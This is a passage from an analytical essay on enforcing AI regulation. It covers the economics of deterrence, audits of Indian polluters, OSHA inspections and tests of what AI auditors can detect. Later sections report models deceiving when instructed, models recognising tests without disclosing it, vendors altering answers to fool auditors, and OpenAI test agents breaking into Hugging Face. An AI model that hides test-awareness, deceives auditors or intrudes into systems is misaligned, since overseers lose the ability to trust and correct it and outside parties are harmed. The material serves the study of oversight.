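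A regulator of AI could arrange most of these. A rival vendor may know a lot about CV tools but could profit from a false accusation, so the regulator would want to verify the vendor's complaint and penalise deliberate lies. An applicant who spends months on a case shows that she takes it seriously, though that burden will discourage others with good cases. An investigator can verify a complaint about selection rates from the employer's records.

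Lupia and McCubbins assume the person raising the alarm is informed, but most job applicants are not. Alarms also fail when the regulator decides not to respond, as happened to many disparate-impact charges under the EEOC's 2025 memo. Mookherjee and Png (1992), in *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law*, conclude that a regulator must monitor companies itself if people report too few offences or investigations cost too much.

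### When it pays a company to comply

Suppose a company can comply with the law at a cost C, or break it and risk a penalty F, which can include lost sales and damage to its reputation as well as a fine. If the chance of detection is p, breaking the law costs pF on average. The company therefore saves money by complying when pF is greater than C, or equivalently when F is greater than C ÷ p. The economist Gary Becker brought the probability of detection into the formal theory of enforcement in 1968.

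The figures in this example are illustrative. Compliance costs a vendor 100,000. Victims notice 30% of breaches, and someone complains about 10% of those. The regulator opens a case for half of the complaints and proves 80% of the cases it opens. The chance that a breach is punished is 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80, or 1.2%, so the penalty must exceed about 8.3 million to make compliance cheaper, on average, than a breach.

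Now suppose an auditor examines every system and catches 60% of breaches. The penalty need only exceed about 167,000. But auditors who depend on their clients may become "captured", meaning that they serve the client's interests. If captured auditors pass four in five of the breaches they find, the chance of detection falls to 12% and the necessary penalty rises to about 833,000. (Field experiments in other industries have measured how often auditors issue false passes.)

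| Regime | Chance of detection | Penalty above which compliance pays | Average cost of a breach to the company if the penalty is 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1.2% | About 8.3 million | 6,000 |
| Audits by honest auditors | 60% | About 167,000 | 300,000 |
| Audits by captured auditors | 12% | About 833,000 | 60,000 |

The last column shows what happens if the penalty equals the harm, assumed to be 500,000 per faulty system. Only honest audits make a breach more expensive than complying, which costs 100,000. Captured auditors are ten times as likely as complaints to expose a breach, but at this penalty a company that cares only about money would choose not to comply under either.

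A legislature might try to make up for rare detection with enormous fines, which would be much cheaper than hiring inspectors, but Polinsky and Shavell point out that a company cannot pay more than it owns. The law may also cap fines at a lower amount, as the EU AI Act does at 3% of turnover for small and medium-sized companies. If the example's figures are in euros, a fine of 8.3 million would require a turnover of about €278 million, which few such companies have. Honest audits could deter a company with a turnover of only about €5.6 million. A start-up whose maximum fine is €60,000 would not comply even if detection were certain, unless it also feared losing sales.

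*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses a similar "compliance game" to discuss India's data protection law and concludes that detection matters more than the size of the penalty. In the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Detection matters more in practice because penalties soon reach the limit of what the law allows or the company can pay.

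An audit before sale also has a penalty built in, because a vendor that fails cannot sell until it has spent the 100,000 on compliance and paid for another audit. If the auditor catches 60% of breaches, skipping compliance becomes unprofitable once the retest and the delay together cost more than about 67,000. A second audit fee of 40,000 and 27,000 in lost sales would be enough, without any fine. With captured auditors, the retest and delay would have to cost more than about 733,000.

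The least reliable number in the example is probably the 3% share of breaches that lead to a complaint, which may be too low for a tool that affects thousands of people. If each of the 3,860 women whose CVs nobody opened had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing and complaining, the chance of at least one complaint would be about 32%. The regulator would then detect about 13% of such breaches, slightly more than the captured auditors. However, it would have to open a case based on a single complaint, and given the evidence on who complains, it may not receive even one.

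### When audits are worth the fee

The comparison must include the cost of audits as well as deterrence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems break the rules, and each of those 100 would cause 500,000 of harm. Each audit costs 40,000, and audits catch 60% of breaches. Auditing every system costs 40 million and finds 60 of the 100 systems that break the rules. If the vendors correct those 60 before use, the audits avert 30 million of harm, which is 10 million less than they cost, before counting any deterrence.

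An audit breaks even when the harm it averts, on average, equals its fee of 40,000. If auditors report 60% of breaches and each report averts 500,000 in harm, the average harm averted per audit is the probability of a breach × 0.60 × 500,000. Audits therefore break even when about 13% of systems are in breach. With captured auditors, who report only 12% of breaches, the break-even share is about 67%.

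Deterrence improves the result. If the prospect of an audit led half of the 100 offending vendors to comply beforehand, the auditors would still catch 30 of the remaining 50, and the total harm averted would be 40 million, equal to the cost of the audits. But correcting each system also costs its vendor 100,000, and with that included, the audits break even only if all 100 vendors comply beforehand.

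Complaint-driven enforcement costs far less than audits but also prevents far less harm. Among 100 faulty systems, the regulator in the example receives three complaints, opens 1.5 cases on average and proves 1.2. This prevents at most 600,000 of harm, and probably less, because some of the harm has already happened. If we ignore unfounded complaints, the cases would be worth pursuing if each cost less than 400,000. A finance ministry could therefore call the complaint system efficient, even though it fails to prevent more than 49 million of harm.

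These calculations simplify in ways that could change the answer. They put a monetary value on discrimination and other rights violations, which many people would refuse to do. They also assume that auditors never fail a sound system, that a system stays the same after its audit, and that every vendor knows whether it is complying. The CV vendor's flaw was unintended, so a penalty could help only by persuading the vendor to spend money looking for problems.

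*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) also links the fee to the detection rate. It models audits of whether companies have removed people's data from trained AI systems, and more intensive audits in the model have a higher chance of detection but cost more. A regulator could therefore buy a cheaper, less intensive audit for a simple tool. The calculation also ignores what a pass is worth to buyers. If 10% of systems are in breach, a pass from an honest auditor lowers the probability that a particular system is in breach to 4.3%. A pass from a captured auditor lowers it only to 8.9%, and the absence of complaints only to 9.7%.

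### Auditing the riskiest systems first

Auditing some systems may be well worth the cost even when auditing all of them produces an overall loss. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 systems have a 30% chance of being in breach and the other 800 have a 5% chance, which still gives 100 breaches in total. Auditing the 200 riskier systems costs 8 million and averts 18 million of harm. Auditing the other 800 costs 32 million and averts 12 million.

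The size of the harm matters as much as the chance of a breach. At this fee and detection rate, an audit pays for itself when the probability of a breach multiplied by the harm exceeds about 67,000. A hospital system that could cause 5 million of harm would be worth auditing even with only a 1.4% chance of a breach. A law that requires the same audit for every system on a list of high-risk uses will probably waste money on some and examine others too lightly.

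*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) gives a related result for people who game an automated decision system. If the operator must audit everyone at the same rate, deterring everyone is optimal only when audits are free, because the people who lose least from being caught are the most expensive to deter. Among AI vendors, these would include small companies with low maximum fines. A regulator might audit them more often than their size would warrant, or rely on its power to stop sales. Mookherjee and Png recommend routine monitoring and graduated fines to deter minor offences, and the maximum fine with a varying rate of investigation for serious ones.

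Targeting is weakened by the fact that the regulator has to estimate risk before it has examined a system, and vendors in a group it never audits have only complaints to fear. Random inspections can cover those vendors too. If public inspectors cost as much as private auditors and also catch 60% of breaches, examining one system in fifty at random would cost 800,000 and give the same 1.2% chance of detection as the complaint system. Examining one in five would cost 8 million and give a 12% chance, the same as captured auditors achieve by examining every system for 40 million. A government could audit the 200 riskiest systems and inspect 40 of the other 800 at random for 9.6 million, and vendors in the low-risk group would still face a 3% chance of detection before anyone complained.

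## Field experiments on auditors and government inspectors

The worked example assumed that auditors who depend on their clients pass four in five of the breaches they find. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how often this happens among auditors of industrial pollution in Gujarat, India, and tested whether auditors become more honest when someone other than the client chooses and pays them. The same team ran an experiment on government inspections in Gujarat, and other economists have studied safety inspections at randomly chosen American workplaces, but none of this research involves software.

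### Audits that cost less than the tests

Gujarat has required private audits since 1996, when its High Court introduced them because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. A plant with high pollution potential hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons. The auditor samples the air and waste water and sends a report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate from the Board every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

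The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. The Board gave the reports only a cursory review because it thought they were inaccurate. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the Board did not follow them up.

Audit prices suggested the same problem. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and plants in the study that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 on average. Three visits to a typical textile plant, with samples and laboratory tests, cost roughly 40,000, so an auditor who did all the work for 24,000 would have lost money. At least some auditors were therefore probably making up readings. A regulator of AI could make the same comparison without technical skill if it had a fair estimate of what the required tests cost.

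### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed a private audit in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. About nine in ten were textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240, the control group, under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
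2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

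The researchers also used the back-checks to estimate the plants' true emissions. The colleges tested for the same pollutants, at the same points in the plant and with the same methods, typically 10 days after the auditor. Near the end of the second year they also visited plants in the control group, whose auditors did not expect back-checks and had no money at stake. Emissions vary from day to day, so honest auditors' readings should sometimes be higher than the back-checks and sometimes lower, but in the control group the differences mostly favoured the plant.

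### Fewer false passes and less pollution

Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot from boiler chimneys), but the back-checks found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. A made-up reading in that range lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously low.

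Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings in the control group were false passes. In the back-checks, 44% of readings were over the limit, so on balance the auditors hid about two thirds of the violations. For particulates, they hid almost nine in ten. The example's assumption of four in five was too high for pollutants as a whole and too low for particulates.

The new system cut false passes by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Auditors now reported roughly 86% of the violations that the back-checks found, though a suspicious number of their particulate readings still fell just below the limit.

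In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants where they had the new terms, so the improvement did not come from choosing better auditors. All of them held the Board's certificate, so accreditation would probably not have prevented the false passes as long as the plants could still choose and pay the auditor.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at 408 plants from both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of organic waste in water, it was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would therefore be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, so the worst plants were far above it.

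The fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false passes. It came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few control plants with extremely high readings also account for part of the fall. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, because the plants had long records of violations.

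The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but those moderately over the limit mostly did not, probably because an honest report of a moderate violation had few consequences for the plant. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

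Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. Between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, and the new system did not clearly increase filing. Some of the plants that didn't file had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants in the control group avoided filing.

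The experiment compared two kinds of mandatory audit, so it does not show how much harm either would prevent in a place that had relied on complaints.

### Why the parts cannot be separated

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. The researchers therefore cannot tell how much of the 80% came from random assignment and how much from the back-checks or the pay.

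They also doubt that the parts would work alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but never faces a back-check can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Back-checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient keep winning business. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the tests.

There is some non-experimental evidence on the individual parts of the new system. Pollution readings in its audits fell gradually during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses for accuracy began, while readings in the control group stayed flat. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate, unless something else changed for the same auditors at the same time. Auditors in the control group also seem to have become more accurate after one of their plants had a back-check. A government that copied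 only one part, such as the random assignment of auditors, could not count on an 80% fall in false passes.

### Twice as many inspections, little less pollution

While the audit experiment was running, the same economists tested whether the Board could reduce pollution by inspecting plants more often. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from the research network that supported the fieldwork, describes a sample of 960 heavily polluting plants in three districts. The researchers randomly chose 481 for extra inspections and left 479 on the Board's usual schedule. Each plant in the first group was due at least one extra visit in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. Board staff could not redirect these visits to plants they thought were worse.

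Recently retired Board engineers and scientists made the extra visits, which raised the average from about two a year to four. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) gave early results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report to their funder. The Board cited more of the extra-inspection plants for violations and threatened more of them with closure, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance. The margin of error around the audit experiment's 0.21 includes 0.1, so the two experiments do not prove that honest audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

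Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) later explained this result in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They found that the Board was already targeting its inspections aggressively before random visits were added. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those the Board expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Using the experiment to model how plants respond, the researchers estimated that inspections the Board chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

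Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* reports that the extra visits found many more plants at one or two times the limit, but no more at five or ten times, because the Board already knew about those and visited them often. The Board reserved its harsh penalties for these extreme cases, so an average plant would have escaped punishment even if an inspector had come every day. Some plants just above the limit moved just below it, but the rest had little reason to change.

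The Gujarat results weaken the theoretical case for random inspections. The earlier calculation assumed that every detected breach was equally likely to be penalized, so more visits always meant more deterrence. In Gujarat, most of the additional breaches that inspectors found were ones the Board seldom punished severely. A regulator in that position could deter more by imposing smaller but more certain penalties, as the economists recommend, than by sending out more inspectors.

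The Board's local knowledge was valuable, but the researchers found that its information on pollution was poor because it had to judge a plant's whole year from a couple of spot checks of about thirty minutes each. Most plants had installed the required equipment, which worked well when they used it, but many did not run it enough. An inspector who only checked that the equipment was there would have missed the violation, and AI management certificates have the same weakness.

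### Random inspections of American workplaces

Inspections had clearer effects in the United States, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners enforce workplace safety. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were not inspected. Injuries fell by about 9% after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. It found no effect on jobs, sales or business survival.

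The regulator chose the 409 workplaces at random, but the researchers did not know which other workplaces could have been chosen. They therefore formed a comparison group by matching businesses on industry, region and other characteristics. For this reason, the US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

A later study of OSHA's federal programme had a proper control group. Each year OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates in hazardous industries, its local offices estimated how many they could inspect, and software picked that many at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared the workplaces picked between 2001 and 2010 with others on the same lists. It estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%.

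The analysis the researchers had committed to in advance gave a weaker result. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, reports a 3% fall in serious injuries over four years at the workplaces the software picked. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures calls the finding highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

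Part of the gap between 3% and 9% exists because inspectors visited only about 80% of the workplaces on their lists and later visited 24% of the control group. A rough correction for both raises the 3% to about 5%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences in the analysis, such as the longer period. The smaller figure is safer to rely on.

Even so, inspections look like good value. Each one cost OSHA about $3,400 and, by Arnold Ventures' estimate, prevented 0.8 injuries, which works out to roughly $4,250 per injury prevented. Using the later estimate of 2.4 injuries, the cost falls to about $1,400. Based on the researchers' figures, a serious injury costs society about $60,000. This comparison leaves out what employers spent on making their workplaces safer.

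Employers reported all of these injury figures. Johnson, Levine and Toffel acknowledge in their online appendix that an inspection might lead employers to report fewer injuries, or to keep fuller records and report more. Their main outcome was injuries that kept people off work, because these are harder to hide. OSHA's checks of employers' records had found little misreporting.

Inspections may have worked better here than in Gujarat partly because the lottery chose only among workplaces that already had high injury rates. OSHA also typically fined employers for the violations it found, whereas the Board saved its harsh penalties for extreme cases. OSHA inspectors discussed hazards with managers as well, which could help an employer that was unaware of a danger. The maker of the CV-ranking tool did not intend the tool's flaw, so it might respond to such a visit even without the threat of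 a large fine.

### Choosing which workplaces to inspect

OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, so their choice matters a lot. OSHA has tended to inspect workplaces that had many injuries in the past. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to look for better targets. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by visiting the workplaces where an inspection would reduce injuries most. Visiting those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. The gains were similar when the researchers used only data that OSHA would have had at the time.

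*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) estimates that using prediction software to target OSHA inspections could have led to up to 16,000 fewer injured workers and a gain of nearly $1 billion over a decade. It also acknowledges that opaque software raises concerns about transparency and fairness. OSHA did not use these targeting rules, so the gains are estimates from past inspections. Employers that learned how the software chose its targets might also change what they reported.

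The economists could measure the effect of an inspection because OSHA chose workplaces by lottery. If OSHA had inspected only the places it considered worst, they would have had difficulty separating the effect of a visit from the effect of being a dangerous workplace. A new AI regulator could therefore learn a lot by keeping some of its inspections random, even if random visits deter fewer breaches at first.

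### From chimneys to AI systems

Back-checks could in some respects be more exact for AI than for pollution. A plant's emissions may change in the ten days between visits, but if the vendor keeps version 4.1 of the CV tool and the auditor keeps its test CVs, a second auditor can run the same files and should get the same scores. An auditor who had invented an impact ratio could not then blame the discrepancy on changed conditions. Systems that give varying answers to the same question would need repeated runs, and the back-check would be impossible if the vendor replaced version 4.1 without keeping a copy.

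Agreeing on what to measure is harder for AI than for pollution. Gujarat's auditors had a list of pollutants, a numerical limit for almost every one and a standard way to take each sample. Two honest auditors of the CV tool might choose different CVs or compare different groups of applicants, so a back-check with a different result would not show that the first auditor had lied. Accuracy pay could do harm, because auditors would earn more by guessing what the second auditor would do than by looking for unusual problems. Back-checks and accuracy pay are safer for measurements that anyone can repeat than for overall judgements about fairness or risk, and they can reveal a dishonest report more easily than a test that was too weak to find the flaw.

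Companies can also prepare for a visit. Auditors in Gujarat scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls that day and switch them off afterwards. An AI vendor could give the auditor a more careful version of its system than the one its customers use. A surprise back-check would have to examine the system in use at an employer or a hospital, so the law would have to give the second auditor access to the customer as well as the vendor.

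An AI regulator would also start with much less information than the inspectors in these studies. The Board had visited its plants for years, and OSHA collected injury figures from 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year. Employers know when a worker is hurt badly enough to stay at home, but an employer using the CV tool may never calculate how many women it rejects. Unless companies have to record and report such figures, a regulator's choice of targets might be little better than random. Chosen inspections achieved three times as much as random ones in a study where the regulator already knew its worst offenders.

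For honest reports to have an effect, a regulator must also act on them. In the year before the audit experiment, the Board cut off utilities at about 10% of the participating plants that filed audits, so plants had reason to fear a bad reading. Most AI regulators have no such record of enforcement yet. Certification before sale depends less on one, because a failed audit already blocks sales.

Duflo and colleagues expect that other industries would need to adapt the design. Where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client, as in finance, they suggest assigning the same auditor for more than one year. This would also apply to a complicated AI system, though an auditor who stays longer has more time to become friendly with the vendor. The researchers also warn that their experiment lasted only two years and that the people doing back-checks might eventually collude with auditors.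 A law that relied on back-checks would need to keep monitoring the people who do them.

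## Laboratory tests of what an AI auditor can detect

The cost calculations above assumed that an honest auditor catches 60% of breaches, but the true rate probably varies widely between faults. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to do three audit tasks to find out what the detection rate depends on. They varied how much of the audited system each network could access, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had.

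### How the experiments worked

Goyal and colleagues call each artificial auditor a probe. They train each probe on examples whose right answers they already know, then test it on new examples.

At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the system's final answer. At the next level, it also receives the raw score behind that answer, which indicates the system's confidence. A neural network computes its answer in a series of stages, or layers. Higher levels of access add the values inside these layers, starting with the layer nearest the answer and working back towards the input. Computing power here means the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in the probe.

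The researchers ran each combination of the three resources 64 times, with different random draws, and looked for combinations that performed equally well. If a probe with many queries and no access to the system's internals does as well as one with few queries and full access, an auditor can substitute one resource for the other. A poor result does not prove that a task is impossible with those resources, because a better probe might exist.

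### Measuring a fairness gap

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small systems that gave yes-or-no answers about two groups of invented people. Some systems treated the groups almost alike, and others treated them differently. The probe had to estimate the gap between the groups' rates of "yes" answers using 4 to 100 queries.

Going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for all but the smallest probes. Using a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points. Access to the system's internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points, and a large probe with 100 queries was accurate without that access.

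A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the system's answers, so an auditor can measure it from the answers alone. The main difficulty is collecting enough of them. The CV-ranking tool, for instance, selects 6% of men and 3.5% of women. If an auditor ran 50 CVs from each group through it, the margin of error on that 2.5-point gap would be about 8 points. The auditor would need roughly 550 CVs from each group to bring the margin below the gap. A vendor worried about its trade secrets could allow that many queries without showing anyone how the tool works.

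The CVs also have to resemble those of real applicants. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) points out that fairness measures depend on the sample, so a company that supplies the test data can choose a sample that makes its system look fair. Missing data can distort a sample without any dishonesty, as happened in New York City's bias audits.

### Catching a company that alters its answers

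An auditor who relies on a system's answers has to trust that they are genuine. Goyal and colleagues tested whether the probe could distinguish genuine answers from altered ones. They trained 1,500 more small systems and simulated a dishonest developer who, when the auditor asked about one case, sometimes returned the system's answer to a different but similar case.

The researchers scored the probes by how often they rated a random altered response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, whether they had 1 query per system or 1,400. Access to the system's raw score added 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the answer added a further 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. Even with all three, the average was only about 0.69, though that figure includes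 probes with very few queries. Going beyond about 100 queries made little difference.

Extra queries cannot replace access to the values inside the network, because an auditor who sees only the answers cannot tell a false "no" from a true one. The internal values depend on the case the developer actually fed into the network, so if that was a different case, they may not match the one the auditor asked about.

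The simulated developer deliberately chose substitutes with a similar level of confidence. When the researchers used a cruder method, the raw score alone was enough to detect the substitution almost every time. They did not test a developer that also forged the internal values, which they expect to be harder than changing an answer.

A company may need to alter only a few answers to hide unfairness. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the minimum number is roughly the excess gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group in the test. Hiding one percentage point of unfairness in a balanced test of 400 people takes two altered answers. If an auditor tested the CV tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the tool would select about 60 men and 35 women. The vendor could raise the impact ratio from 0.58 to the required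 0.8 by changing 13 of the 2,000 answers.

Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report of a similar case, in which Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. Meta then ran those searches itself and deleted what it found, which made the problem look smaller without the cost of checking every advertiser.

A company can also answer the auditor honestly and switch systems later. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) consider a company that passes an audit and then switches to a model that gives the same answers on the audited cases but not on others. In their tests on student, credit and criminal-justice data, larger audits reduced the scope for this but did not eliminate it. Auditing borderline cases worked better than auditing random ones. Their analysis assumes the company wants to be as unfair as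 possible, which few vendors would. A vendor is more likely to switch because the unfair version is cheaper to run or sells better.

Auditors have some defences that do not require seeing inside the model. They can include cases whose true answers they already know, perhaps because they bought the product as an ordinary customer. If the auditor of the CV tool knew 100 of the 2,000 answers, and the vendor could not tell which, the auditor would have about a 48% chance of catching at least one of 13 changes.

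Godinot and colleagues propose that a regulator make the company answer a much larger set of cases than the audit needs. Encryption would let the auditor retrieve some of the answers without the company learning which ones. The company would then have to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, and would be more likely to get caught. But it could still use a fairer model that it never sells to answer every query, so the auditor would need some answers known to come from the version that customers use.

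### Lies, and models that recognise a test

Goyal and colleagues' final task was to detect lies by four large language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Each model had judged about 450 statements true or false, sometimes after an instruction to deceive the user. Llama, for example, correctly called Bishkek the capital of Kyrgyzstan when told to be truthful, but called it a traditional dish when told to deceive. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly.

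The table gives the average scores for the largest probe, on the same scale as before.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also the probability of each word | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to one layer gave nearly all the benefit of full access. On average, 100 transcripts with that layer were slightly more useful than 3,000 without it. For Mistral, though, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layer.

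These scores fell sharply when the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training examples. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, users who said they meant harm asked the models dangerous multiple-choice questions, and an answer counted as a lie if it differed from the model's usual one. In this test, the probes did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral. More training examples made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse on average, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind. An auditor who bought a lie detector because it scored 0.99 could be badly misled.

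Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. A model might then behave well because it is being tested or, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes, badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Either way, the auditor learns less about how the model behaves with real users. This problem arises with language models and AI agents. A simple CV scorer cannot recognise a test, although its vendor can.

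A model may notice that it is being tested and not reveal it. In UK AI Security Institute tests reported in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. In another case, described in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator thought the tests were unreliable.

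It's less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also describes an experiment on a model trained to behave differently under test. Researchers adjusted the model's internal values, which made it behave during a test as it did with real users. An auditor could try the same method, but only with white-box access.

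### Carnegie Mellon's trial of an assurance process

Auditors can also ask how a company built its system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for this, designed at Carnegie Mellon University. An assessor interviews everyone from senior managers to the people the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading" and recommends improvements.

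The researchers tried the process on two systems. They interviewed four employees about a private company's abandoned tool for labelling business documents, and seven people about a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They also showed it to six experts in auditing and governance.

The interviews uncovered problems that no set of test queries would have found. Managers had pushed for the document tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI. In one project, the developers hadn't properly consulted the intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". A housing worker wanted to know how the system affected people but had no way to find out. Both projects had lost staff who could have explained early decisions.

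Most experts found the process comprehensive and easy to learn, but one thought it too general. Some warned that different assessors might reach different judgements, and that mistakes could be serious for a risky system. Several staff without technical backgrounds struggled with the questions. One expert couldn't imagine any former employer volunteering for an outside assessment.

Kim and colleagues did not collect data or performance results for either system, so they could not have found a flaw like the CV tool's. A full assessment without this information would presumably have received the lowest of the four overall grades in their process, which is for inadequate access. They ran the pilots themselves without a comparison group, and they call the evidence exploratory. PwC, an accounting firm that could profit from a market in AI assurance, provided part of their funding.

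### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, send two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and had seven agreed questions to answer.

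OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered and could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would work. The researchers could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

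The terms were restrictive, but OpenAI cooperated in other ways. It first supplied about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI added a much broader set, for a total of about 1,300. METR took no payment, and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. METR also acknowledged that the report's possible effect on companies' willingness to invite outsiders in future had influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

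More time might have helped as much as more access. Many transcripts were too long to read in full, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and did not notice some of the agents' mistakes for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes, could take weeks or months.

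### What a regulator could do with access

A regulator with legal powers, such as a market surveillance authority in the EU, would not have to accept such terms. For a fairness complaint, it could calculate the impact ratio from the employer's records. Those records are also harder to falsify than answers to an auditor's queries, because the vendor cannot easily change scores its customer has already received.

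Inspecting a model's internal workings takes much more skill. Staff would have to build a probe, find examples with known answers to train it on, and check that it also works on the faults that concern them. Computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Goyal and colleagues needed 2.4 hours of processor time to run the main set of transcripts through all four language models, although training thousands of versions of the probe took another 458 hours. A regulator without suitable staff could hire private auditors and use its own powers to get them access, as the EU's AI Office may do for systems under its remit.

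Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify the combination of access, data and computing power for each type of audit. Under proposed laws that promise only "model access", an auditor checking a hiring tool might be able to see its internal workings but have too few queries to measure the gap between its results for men and women.

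## New York City's hiring law, which combined private audits with complaints

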